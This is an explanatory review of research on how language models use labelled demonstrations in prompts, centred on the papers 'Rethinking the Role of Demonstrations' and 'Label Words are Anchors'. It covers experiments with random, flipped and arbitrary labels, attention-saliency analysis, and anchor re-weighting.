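# How Language Models Use Labelled Examples in a Prompt: "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" and "Label Words are Anchors"

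## Demonstrations in a prompt and what the two papers asked

In-context learning means getting a language model to perform a task by placing a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To sort film reviews, someone can therefore write out a few reviews with a verdict after each, add a new review, and check which verdict the model makes most probable. The older method, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights using labelled data, which is often impractical for a very large model. Brown and colleagues proposed in-context learning as an alternative in 2020, in the paper that introduced GPT-3.

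The method worked before anybody could explain why, and two papers from successive years of EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, shaped the search for an explanation. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked which features of the examples matter. They are best known for finding that random labels lower accuracy only slightly. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked how the information in the examples reaches the answer, and proposed that it passes through the label words, which they named anchors.

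Sewon Min and six co-authors worked at the University of Washington, Meta AI and the Allen Institute for AI, and their paper appeared at the 2022 conference in Abu Dhabi. Lean Wang and seven co-authors worked at Peking University and WeChat AI, part of the Chinese company Tencent. Their paper appeared at the conference in Singapore in December 2023, and Wang's home page lists it as winner of the Best Long Paper Award.

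### One prompt and its parts

A short prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews might run as follows:

```
Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot drags for two hours. Sentiment: negative
Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations. Each has an input (the text of the review) and a label. The label word is the word that states the label, here "positive" or "negative". The third line holds the query, the new input whose label the model must predict. The template is the fixed text around inputs and labels ("Review:" and "Sentiment:"). The label space is the set of labels that the task allows, here positive and negative. Without the first two lines, the prompt would be zero-shot.

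Wang and colleagues used this template for film reviews. By default, Min and colleagues used simpler templates that separate the input from its label with a line break or a space, without a cue such as "Sentiment:" to indicate what kind of answer should follow.

### Four ways to label the same demonstrations

An experimenter can change only the label words and keep the reviews and template the same. This report refers to four kinds of labels. Gold labels are the correct labels from the dataset. Random labels are picked by chance from the label space. Flipped labels swap "positive" and "negative" throughout, so every label is wrong. Arbitrary labels consistently replace each real label with a symbol that has no meaning for the task, such as "foo" or "bar".

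To see what each version can reveal, it helps to imagine two extreme models. Both can tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one without error. One of them ignores how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, and relies on what it already has from training about the words "positive" and "negative". The other goes entirely by the pairing. On a balanced test set, with half the reviews favourable, they would score like this:

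| Labels | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Model that ignores the pairing | Model that follows the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive | negative | 100% | 100% |
| Random (one possible draw) | positive | positive | 100% | 50% on average over draws |
| Flipped | negative | positive | 100% | 0% |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | 50% | 100% |

Gold labels cannot separate the two models at all. A high score with correct demonstrations is compatible with either.

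Random labels do separate them, though less sharply than the name suggests, because random labels in a balanced two-class task are right half the time. With two demonstrations, both labels are right in a quarter of draws, where the pairing model scores 100%, and both are wrong in another quarter, where it scores 0%. In the remaining half, the two demonstrations carry the same label, so the model has no rule to follow and has to guess, which brings its average score to 50%.

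Min and colleagues used sixteen demonstrations by default. With two possible labels, sixteen random labels include eight correct ones on average, and about one set in twenty-six has twelve or more correct. Comparing gold with random labels therefore compares fully correct labels with roughly half-correct ones, and a small gap in performance does not show how the model would do if every label were wrong.

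How many random labels are correct also depends on how they are drawn. If nine reviews in ten are positive and the random labels follow the same frequencies, 82% of them will be correct (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Min and colleagues gave every label an equal chance in their main experiments and tried matching the label frequencies as a variant.

Flipped labels make a harsher test. A model that fully follows them scores near 0% against the true labels, or about 10% if it judges sentiment correctly nine times in ten. Confusion alone would lower accuracy to 50% on a balanced test. To score much lower, the model has to distinguish positive from negative reviews and then give the opposite label.

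In their always-wrong condition, Min and colleagues give each demonstration a label picked at random from the incorrect ones. This is the same as flipping the labels when there are only two, but with three or more, the wrong label can vary. One favourable review might be labelled "neutral" and the next "negative", so the prompt contains no consistent alternative rule that a model could infer.

With arbitrary labels, a model gets no help from the meaning of the label words. Nothing in ordinary English connects a warm review with "foo", so the model can beat chance only by using the pairing in the prompt. Min and colleagues also replaced the labels, using random English words such as "unanimity" and "wave", but they assigned those words to inputs at random, so no rule connected input and label. Their condition therefore tests whether the model needs to see the label space, not whether it can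 learn a new mapping.

### Direct and channel scoring

There are two ways to turn a language model's probabilities into a choice of label, and Min and colleagues used both. Write x for the query, y for a candidate label, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) for the k demonstrations. Direct scoring chooses the label y that maximises

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

the probability of the label given the demonstrations and the query. In the film example, the model might give "positive" a probability of 0.30 at the end of the prompt and "negative" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Direct scoring compares only the two allowed labels and answers "positive". Zero-shot scoring is the same with the demonstrations left out: P(y | x).

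Channel scoring reverses the roles of input and label. The prompt now puts each label before its review, and the experimenter runs it once for every candidate label, choosing the y that maximises

P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y).

For the third review, the model computes the probability of the words "I would happily watch it again" after the label "positive" and after the label "negative". The prediction is the label that makes the review more probable. Bayes' rule connects the two methods, since P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). If all labels were equally likely beforehand and the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, both methods would give the same answer. Real models are not that consistent, so the two methods can disagree.

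The difference between direct and channel scoring matters when an experimenter changes the labels. Under direct scoring, the model has to produce a label word, so demonstrations that show which words are allowed might help a good deal. Under channel scoring, the label is part of the given text, and the model has to produce the review. Min and colleagues tested six language models with both methods and counted each pairing as a separate model, so "twelve models" in their paper means six sets of weights.

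### Inside the model

Explaining what Wang and colleagues asked requires some terms for a model's internals. The models in both papers are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A long label such as "Abbreviation" can take up several tokens, and in that case Wang and colleagues used the first.

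The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The hidden state for "positive" at first represents little more than the word itself, and each layer adds to it. Wang and colleagues call the layers near the input shallow and those from around the midpoint onward deep. In GPT2-XL, their main model, the deep layers are 25 to 48 out of 48.

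Each layer has several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it, with the weights adding up to one. It then collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and the layer adds the result to the token's hidden state. A large weight from the last token to "positive" means the head is taking much of its information from that position.

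A token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The models learn to predict each next token, and if a position had access to later text, its input would already contain the answer. The design therefore sets all attention weights on later tokens to zero.

Because of that restriction, the hidden states for "A warm and funny film" in the sample prompt cannot depend on the label that follows. The word "positive" is the first position at which the model can combine that review with its label. Its hidden state cannot depend on the second demonstration or the query. Any information from the demonstrations that the model uses to answer the query must reach the final colon, the position from which the model predicts the answer under direct scoring. The token just before a label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:", is called the forerunner token. Its hidden state can contain information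 about the review but cannot depend on which label comes next.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose a researcher records the attention weights at the final colon and notices that, whenever the model answers "positive", the colon puts more weight on the earlier word "positive" than on "negative". This correlation fits the idea that the model takes its answer from the label word. It also fits a different explanation, in which earlier layers have already determined the sentiment of the query, and both the attention pattern and the answer reflect that.

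In an intervention, the researcher changes the component and runs the model again. They might set the attention weights on the label words to zero, leave everything else alone, and count how many answers change. If many change, and blocking an equal number of other words changes few, the answers depend on the path through the label words. This is better evidence than the correlation, but deleting a path can push the model into a state that never arises in normal use, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to what the path normally does. If nothing changes, a second path may have carried the same information.

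Wang and colleagues tested one half of their hypothesis with an intervention, blocking attention from label words to the text before them. They tested the other half, the step from label words to the answer, by observation, measuring how closely attention at the last token tracks the prediction.

Min and colleagues also ran interventions, but on the prompt. Their experiments can show that a feature of the demonstrations affects accuracy, but not where inside the model the effect arises. They separated four features: whether each input has its correct label, what kind of text the inputs come from, which labels appear, and whether the prompt keeps the format of inputs paired with labels.

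### Two views of what demonstrations do

When the two papers appeared, researchers held two views of in-context learning. On one view, demonstrations identify a task that the model has already learned. Min and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Reynolds and McDonell, who argued in 2021 that demonstrations are for "task location" and that the ability to perform the task comes from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations are unnecessary. Min and colleagues disagree, and consider them the easiest and least ambiguous way to prompt a model to perform a task.

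Xie and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form, as Bayesian inference in which the model uses the demonstrations to recover a latent concept. A simple version looks like this:

P(label | prompt) = Σ P(label | task, query) × P(task | demonstrations), summed over possible tasks.

The demonstrations act only through the second factor, by shifting probability among tasks the model learned in training. For example, two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" strongly suggest that the task is sentiment classification, even if the labels are swapped.

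On the other view, demonstrations teach a new mapping from inputs to labels, much as training data would. Wang and colleagues cite two 2022 papers, by von Oswald and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, that compare in-context learning to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The two papers suggest that something similar happens while the model processes the prompt, without changing its weights.

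The "locating" and "learning" views differ most clearly on flipped and arbitrary labels, but they are less distinct than their names suggest. Suppose a Bayesian model has "reversed sentiment" among its available tasks, with starting odds of 1 to 1,000 against ordinary sentiment, and each flipped demonstration is nine times as probable under the reversed task as under the ordinary one. After three flipped demonstrations, the odds still favour ordinary sentiment (729 to 1,000), but after four they favour reversed sentiment by more than six to one. The model would seem to ignore the labels in a short prompt and follow them in a longer one, although it updates its odds in the same way in both.

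The disagreement is partly about the word "learning". Min and colleagues distinguish two senses. In the strict sense, a model learns a task only if it captures the correspondence between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. The broader sense includes adapting to the kind of text, the range of labels and the format, so a model could learn in this sense even if it ignored which label was paired with each input.

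## How much correct labels matter

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters (weights), to GPT-3, with about 175 billion. They used two scoring methods with each model, for a total of twelve set-ups. One of the six, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large trained further on many labelled datasets, laid out as demonstrations and a query, specifically to make it better at in-context learning.

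The 26 datasets consisted of 16 classification tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and 10 multiple-choice tasks, such as science questions. For each dataset, the researchers drew 16 demonstrations from the training examples and repeated the test with five different draws. GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model called fairseq were expensive to run, so they tested those two on only six datasets, with three draws. They scored multiple-choice tasks by accuracy and classification tasks by macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each label, so a model gains little by always giving the most common label.

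### Random labels and wrong labels

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all set-ups. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Drawing the random labels in proportion to their real frequencies reduced the loss, for example from 5.0 points to 3.5 for GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) with channel scoring.

Since random labels are often correct by chance, Min and colleagues also lowered the share of correct labels step by step to zero on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of its improvement over zero-shot in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its improvement in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still scored above zero-shot.

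The gap between gold and random labels was also small with hand-written templates and with different numbers of demonstrations. It was mostly between 0.8 and 1.6 points, with one exception of 4.4 points at four demonstrations. Scores rose little beyond eight demonstrations, even with gold labels. If the models were working out the task from the input-label pairs, one would expect more pairs to help more.

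### What the demonstrations contribute instead

If pairing inputs with their correct labels improves performance so little, something else in the demonstrations must explain the gain. Min and colleagues looked for it by keeping the labels random and disrupting one other feature at a time.

Min and colleagues tested how much the inputs matter by replacing them with news sentences of similar length, so that a prompt about financial sentiment might contain a description of a lithograph labelled "neutral". This lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they examined. The exception was MetaICL with direct scoring. They suggest that familiar inputs help because they make the task more like ordinary text prediction, where a passage is usually followed by similar text.

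"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested how much the label space matters by using random English words as labels. Direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower with these words than with random labels from the real label space. Channel models, which do not have to produce the label, scored 0 to 2 points lower.

Format also mattered. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as badly as zero-shot prompts, or worse. Keeping the format could preserve most of the gain from demonstrations, even with random content. Direct MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations were random news sentences with random labels from the label space. Channel GPT-J kept 87% when real inputs were paired with random English words.

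MetaICL showed all these patterns most strongly, and replacing correct labels with random ones lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training led it to use easy features of the examples, such as format, and to ignore a harder one, the pairing of inputs with labels.

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" suggests that the models had already learned the link between, say, a warm review and the word "positive" from ordinary text, and that demonstrations prompt the models to use it. If so, in-context learning may fail on a task whose rule the model has not already learned, and someone with unlabelled examples can get most of the benefit of demonstrations by attaching labels at random.

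"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" acknowledges limits to its findings. It tested only classification and multiple-choice tasks, and it notes earlier evidence that models rely more on correct labels in synthetic tasks. The averages also hid some large gaps, the largest nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. Even with gold labels, several direct models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so bad labels could hardly lower their performance there.

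### Differences between tasks

At the same conference, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages had misled people. They ran GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets and proposed two measures of how much correct labels matter.

The first, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy as the share of correct labels changes:

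accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of demonstrations with correct labels)

The sensitivity, β₁, averaged about 0.31 in Yoo and colleagues' set-up, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. At that rate, random labels in a balanced two-class task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, much more than the 2.6 points in "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations". Part of the difference comes from method. Yoo and colleagues used direct scoring and measured accuracy, and they found that channel scoring reduces sensitivity.

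Their other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations disappears when the labels are random:

GLER = (gold score − random-label score) / (gold score − zero-shot score)

Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 80% with gold labels and 71% with random labels. GLER is then (80 − 71) / (80 − 50) = 0.3, so using random labels instead of gold ones loses 30% of the gain over zero-shot. Yoo and colleagues cut off values below 0 and above 1.

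The effect of random labels varied widely. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences that Min and colleagues had not used, GPT-J's score fell from 90.3% with gold labels to 53.6% with random ones. It scored 75.5% with no demonstrations, so randomly labelled demonstrations were worse than none. On the same dataset, GPT-NeoX's score fell only from 88.3% to 84.9%.

The largest sensitivity, 0.815, came from a hate-speech dataset, and I would not put much weight on it as evidence about pairing.

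About nine in ten of the test posts have the same label. GPT-NeoX scored 85.0% with gold labels and 13.2% with every label wrong. But when Yoo and colleagues shuffled the gold labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the pairing but keeps the label frequencies, it scored 89.5%, the same as always giving the common label. The wrong labels therefore lowered accuracy mainly by making the rare label look common. Label frequencies don't explain the whole effect, though, because when the researchers balanced the labels in the demonstrations for datasets of this kind, the average sensitivity was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

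Low sensitivities can also be misleading, because Yoo and colleagues found them mostly on tasks that the model could barely do. On pairs of medical questions, where guessing scores about 50%, GPT-J scored 50.9% with gold labels and 50.4% with random labels. Including such tasks in an average makes correct labels look less important than they are on tasks where in-context learning works.

### Task recognition, task learning and model size

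Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that demonstrations work in two ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the labels and applies what it already has from training. Which label belongs to which input makes no difference:

P(label | query, input–label pairs) = P(label | query, inputs, labels)

In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves, so the pairing is essential.

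The experiments measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary labels such as numbers and letters. Even "0" has negative associations in ordinary text, so each prompt used a new random assignment of symbols to classes. The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families.

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations increased, and even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points. Accuracy with arbitrary labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label accuracy. So the gap between gold and random labels widens with model size, and it is small under the conditions Min and colleagues mostly tested, which were models of 13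 billion parameters or fewer with sixteen demonstrations.

The separation between recognition and learning is imperfect. A model that can learn from pairs can also learn from wrong pairs, so the random-label curve might be flat because better recognition is offset by more harm from the wrong labels. Pan and colleagues also concede that learning a new mapping could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to something from its training.

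Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models sixteen demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. Averaged over six two-class tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It therefore mostly followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

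Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with scale, but their evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it look. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and they classed the largest GPT-3 model as "small" because it behaved like the small ones, even though it has about 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models make a better comparison, since they share training data and differ only in size. With flipped labels, accuracy in the PaLM models went as low as 31%.

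Training mattered as well as size. The Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below chance with flipped labels, but they learned arbitrary labels better than plain PaLM did. Instruction training seems to have improved the models' ability to learn from input-label pairs, but increased their reliance on the familiar meanings of label words even more.

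Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, objected that accuracy can miss the effect of random labels. If random labels reduce a model's probability for the correct label from 0.95 to 0.60, its accuracy does not change. They therefore measured the log likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They also included as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt.

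By this measure, random labels almost always hurt performance if the model could do the task at all. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did worse with them on all nine datasets. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they did not look at probabilities, stopped at sixteen demonstrations, used only one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks where the models may have been close to guessing.

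They also had models decide which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have appeared in the training data. Nearly all the models did better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with a strict view that demonstrations only indicate which already learned task to perform, although the models may have learned in training how to tell authors apart in general.

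Their results on flipped labels fall between the two positions. Even fairly small models learned the flipped rule to some extent, contrary to what Wei and colleagues found. But every model's predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap in certainty levelled off instead of closing. When the rule changed partway through the prompt, the demonstrations nearer the query had more influence on the predictions.

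### Flipped labels in newer small models

All those models are now old. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. The accuracies on SST-2, measured against the true labels, were:

| Model | Zero-shot | Eight gold | One flipped | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
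| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 63.8% | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
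| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, and his main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. If the true label is "positive", the flipped one is "negative", and no answer can be both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

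The evidence therefore has to come from the accuracies and from how often models followed the prompt. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's main example, gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time with eight demonstrations, so it neither kept to the labels' ordinary meaning nor reliably reversed it. The base version scored 37.4%, giving the flipped label in the other 62.6% of cases. This partial flipping is evidence against the paper's title.

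Accuracy was still falling at eight demonstrations for most of these models, so the experiment does not show where it would have stopped. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports gains from flipped demonstrations in all the models tested, some with only about 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters, so a firm lower limit on model size looks doubtful.

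### When the prompt is the only source of the rule

Models can classify sentiment without demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two tasks that require them. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model must work out which. Given "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", it should infer addition and answer 9 for "6 ? 3". In the other, the model must learn what made-up words mean.

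They then corrupted a single demonstration, for instance by adding "7 ? 2 = 5", which fits subtraction. Across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell substantially when the prompt also contained seven correct demonstrations. The errors were also systematic. In the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer wrong, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

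This is nearly the opposite of the 2022 result, and the choice of task probably explains most of the difference. A model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones can rely on that ability when the labels are wrong, but in this task it has only the demonstrations to go on.

Labels can also matter a lot on ordinary text when the demonstrations closely resemble the query. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 70 billion parameters sort political texts into categories, using the training examples most similar to each query as demonstrations. This helped considerably on two of the three datasets. Taking the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, recovered 74–93% of the improvement. Changing the labels but not the texts shifted the models' predictions towards the new labels. Written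 definitions of the categories weakened this effect but did not remove it.

However, correct labels are not enough to make a demonstration useful. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. When these reviews replaced ordinary demonstrations, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score. They propose that many negated examples bias the model towards finding reversals where there are none. This fits the earlier finding that the kind of input in the demonstrations matters apart from the labels. Both 2026 experiments used open-weight models, so it is still unclear how the strongest commercial models respond to altered labels.

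## How label words carry information to the answer

Wang and colleagues proposed that information from the demonstrations reaches the answer in two steps. In the shallow layers, information moves into each label word from the text before it. In the deep layers, that information moves from the label words to the final position, where the model uses it to predict the answer.

In the sample prompt, "positive" follows "A warm and funny film." On this account, attention heads in the early layers move information about that review into the hidden state of "positive", which comes to represent something like "the label that followed a warm review". The word "negative" gathers information about the slow film in the same way. Many layers later, the final colon holds some information about the query, "I would happily watch it again". It attends more to "positive" than to "negative", and the model answers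 "positive". (Wang and colleagues write only that label words form "semantic representations", so this is one way of filling in the details.)

### Saliency scores

The hypothesis came from measuring which attention weights matter to the answer. A weight can be large without mattering much, for instance if the position it points to holds nothing useful. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. For layer l, the saliency score is

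I_l = | Σ_h A_{h,l} × ∂L/∂A_{h,l} |

where A_{h,l} holds the attention weights of head h, L is the loss, and the sum runs over all the heads in the layer. Each pair of tokens gets its own score.

Suppose one head at the final colon puts an attention weight of 0.2 on "positive", and the loss gradient for that weight is −1.5. The product is −0.3, so removing the connection would raise the loss by roughly 0.3. If another head has a product of +0.3 for the same pair of tokens, the two cancel and the score is zero, even though both heads affect the answer. Taking absolute values before summing prevents this cancellation and gave similar results.

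Wang and colleagues then averaged the scores over three groups of connections:

- S_wp covers connections from earlier text to label words, such as from "funny" to "positive".
- S_pq covers connections from label words to the final position, here from "positive" and "negative" to the last colon.
- S_ww covers all other connections, such as from "warm" to "funny".

"Label Words are Anchors" computed these averages for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews, two classes), TREC (question types, six), AGNews (news topics, four) and EmoC (emotions in dialogues, four). Each prompt had one demonstration per class. In the shallow layers, S_wp was high and S_pq was low. With depth, S_wp shrank and S_pq became the largest of the three. S_wp and S_pq were both usually above S_ww.

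Because these scores are averages per connection, they don't show how much information passes through label words in total. A prompt with two demonstrations has only two connections from label words to the final colon, while S_ww typically averages over hundreds. A high S_pq means that those two connections matter more, on average, than connections elsewhere. The final colon also attends to the template and the query, but S_ww averages those connections together with all the others.

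The scores are also linear estimates of what removing a connection would do. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in a closely related gradient estimate to how the rest of the network responds to a change. *AtP* (2024) describes a different failure. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its inputs barely move the weights, so the gradient misses what a large change would do. The saliency score avoids this problem within the layer it measures because it uses the gradient on the attention weights, but the problem can still arise in later layers. Researchers still use the score. *METER* (2026), for example, adapts it to track the flow from evidence to the selected answer in causal reasoning questions.

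### Blocking the label words

To test the gathering step, Wang and colleagues stopped each label word from attending to any earlier token by setting those attention weights to zero, in either the first five layers or the last five. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen non-label words. They ran the test on both GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

"Label Words are Anchors" measures the effect in two ways. Label loyalty is how often the model gives the same label with and without the block. Word loyalty takes the five most probable next words with and without the block, and divides the number of words in both lists by the number in either. On one AGNews article, the model chose "World" both times. Without the block, its five most probable words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the first five layers blocked, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text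 marker and "A". The two lists share no words, so word loyalty for this article is zero even though the label didn't change.

Blocking label words in the first five layers had a large effect on both measures, while blocking them in the last five layers, or blocking random words, had almost no effect. Because the experiment intervened directly on the models' processing, it is good evidence that their outputs depend on the information that reaches label words in the early layers.

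The contrast with the last five layers is less informative than it looks, though. Information that a label word takes in at the last layer can't reach the final colon, because there is no later layer to carry it there, and information taken in just before that has few layers left in which to reach it. This makes it harder to explain why blocking a larger number of deep layers also had a negligible effect. Still, the comparison with random words in the same early layers is probably better evidence.

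The test also doesn't show what information the label words gather, because the block cuts them off from the review, the template and any earlier demonstrations all at once. In the AGNews example, the model seems to have lost the information that a topic should come next, which is different from losing the content of a demonstration. For newer models, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports more specific evidence that attention heads write the class of the preceding sentence into the label token, though mostly in the middle layers.

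Loyalty is also different from accuracy. A low loyalty score means that the outputs changed, and on a dataset where the model was usually wrong, some of those changes could have been improvements.

### Attention and the predicted label

For the reading step, Wang and colleagues added up the attention from the final position, a colon, to each label word across all heads in a layer, and used AUC-ROC to measure how well it predicted the model's own answer. Given one random query that the model classified as positive and one that it classified as negative, the AUC-ROC for "positive" is the probability that the colon attends more to that word in the first query's prompt than in the second's. Attention unrelated to the answer would give 0.5, and attention that separated the answers perfectly would give 1.

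Averaged over the four datasets, the score came close to 0.8 in the deep layers of both models. Wang and colleagues also added up the amounts by which each layer's score exceeded 0.5. Shallow layers accounted for almost none of the total, which rose mainly from the middle layers on. They interpret a layer's share as its contribution to the prediction, but the calculation only adds up correlations. If four layers scored 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the last would account for half the total (0.3 out of 0.6) even if its attention had no effect on the answer.

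This test shows only a correlation, so the attention may reflect an answer that earlier layers have already settled. When the labels are ordinary words, the final colon might also attend to "positive" because the word's everyday meaning fits a happy query, without using any information that the word gathered from its demonstration. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) gives another reason for caution about inferring importance from attention. It found that attention weights in recurrent networks, an older design, correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, although they agreed better in a simple non-recurrent model.

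Wang and colleagues intervened on the model in two of the applications they built on the hypothesis, but they did not report the more direct test of blocking attention from the final position to the label words.

### Re-weighting the anchors

Anchor re-weighting changes how strongly the final position attends to each label word. The idea comes from the formula for attention. A head computes a query vector q for the position that is reading and a key vector k for each position it can read from. (This "query" is unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt.) The weight on a position is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the vectors. Comparing label word i with the last label word, C, gives

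log(Aᵢ / A_C) = q·(kᵢ − k_C) / √d.

This has the form of logistic regression, a standard method that classifies an input by a weighted sum of its features. Here the features are the entries of q, and the weights come from the label words' keys. Logistic regression normally has an intercept, a constant that makes one class more likely whatever the input. Wang and colleagues added one by multiplying the attention on each label word by exp(βᵢ), where βᵢ is a number learned from data. A βᵢ of 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the attention.

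They learned a separate βᵢ for every label word in every head and layer, using four extra labelled examples per class. Since GPT2-XL has 1,200 attention heads, this comes to 2,400 numbers on SST-2, trained on eight reviews. The accuracies were:

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28% | 57.56% | 73.32% | 15.44% | 51.90% |
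| Five demonstrations per class (three for AGNews) | 64.75% | 60.40% | 52.52% | 9.80% | 46.87% |
| One demonstration per class, re-weighted | 90.07% | 60.92% | 81.94% | 41.64% | 68.64% |

The second row is the fairer comparison because it also uses extra labelled examples. But adding them to the prompt made the average worse, so this baseline is even easier to beat than the one with a single demonstration per class.

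SST-2 and EmoC account for about four fifths of the average gain, and the baseline is weak on both. *SemEval-2019 Task 3* (Chatterjee, Narahari and colleagues, 2019), which describes the EmoC data, reports that 4,677 of the 5,509 dialogues in the final test set are labelled "Others". Answering "Others" every time would therefore score about 85% on a random sample, more than twice the re-weighted score. A model that scores 15.44% on such a sample labels at most 18% of the "Others" dialogues correctly.

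The demonstrations may even have hurt performance. In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT2-XL without demonstrations, using slightly different prompts, and got 74.76% on SST-2 and 37.88% on EmoC. Both scores are well above those in the table for one demonstration per class, and the EmoC score is only about four points below the re-weighted one.

This suggests that much of the gain comes from correcting a bias towards certain answers, which an intercept can do. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for good reviews and 0.7 for bad ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will call every review positive, but a cut-off of 0.8 would separate them perfectly. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, found better cut-offs by looking for clusters in a model's outputs on unlabelled text. In their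 four-shot test, this raised GPT2-XL's accuracy on SST-2 from 66.3% to 90.4%, about the same as re-weighting achieved. Their method needs no labels for the extra text and doesn't rely on the theory that label words act as anchors. Wang and colleagues did not compare re-weighting with a method of this kind.

Re-weighting the attention on label words can change the model's answers. This is some causal evidence for the reading step, but it doesn't establish that the unmodified model relies mainly on that step.

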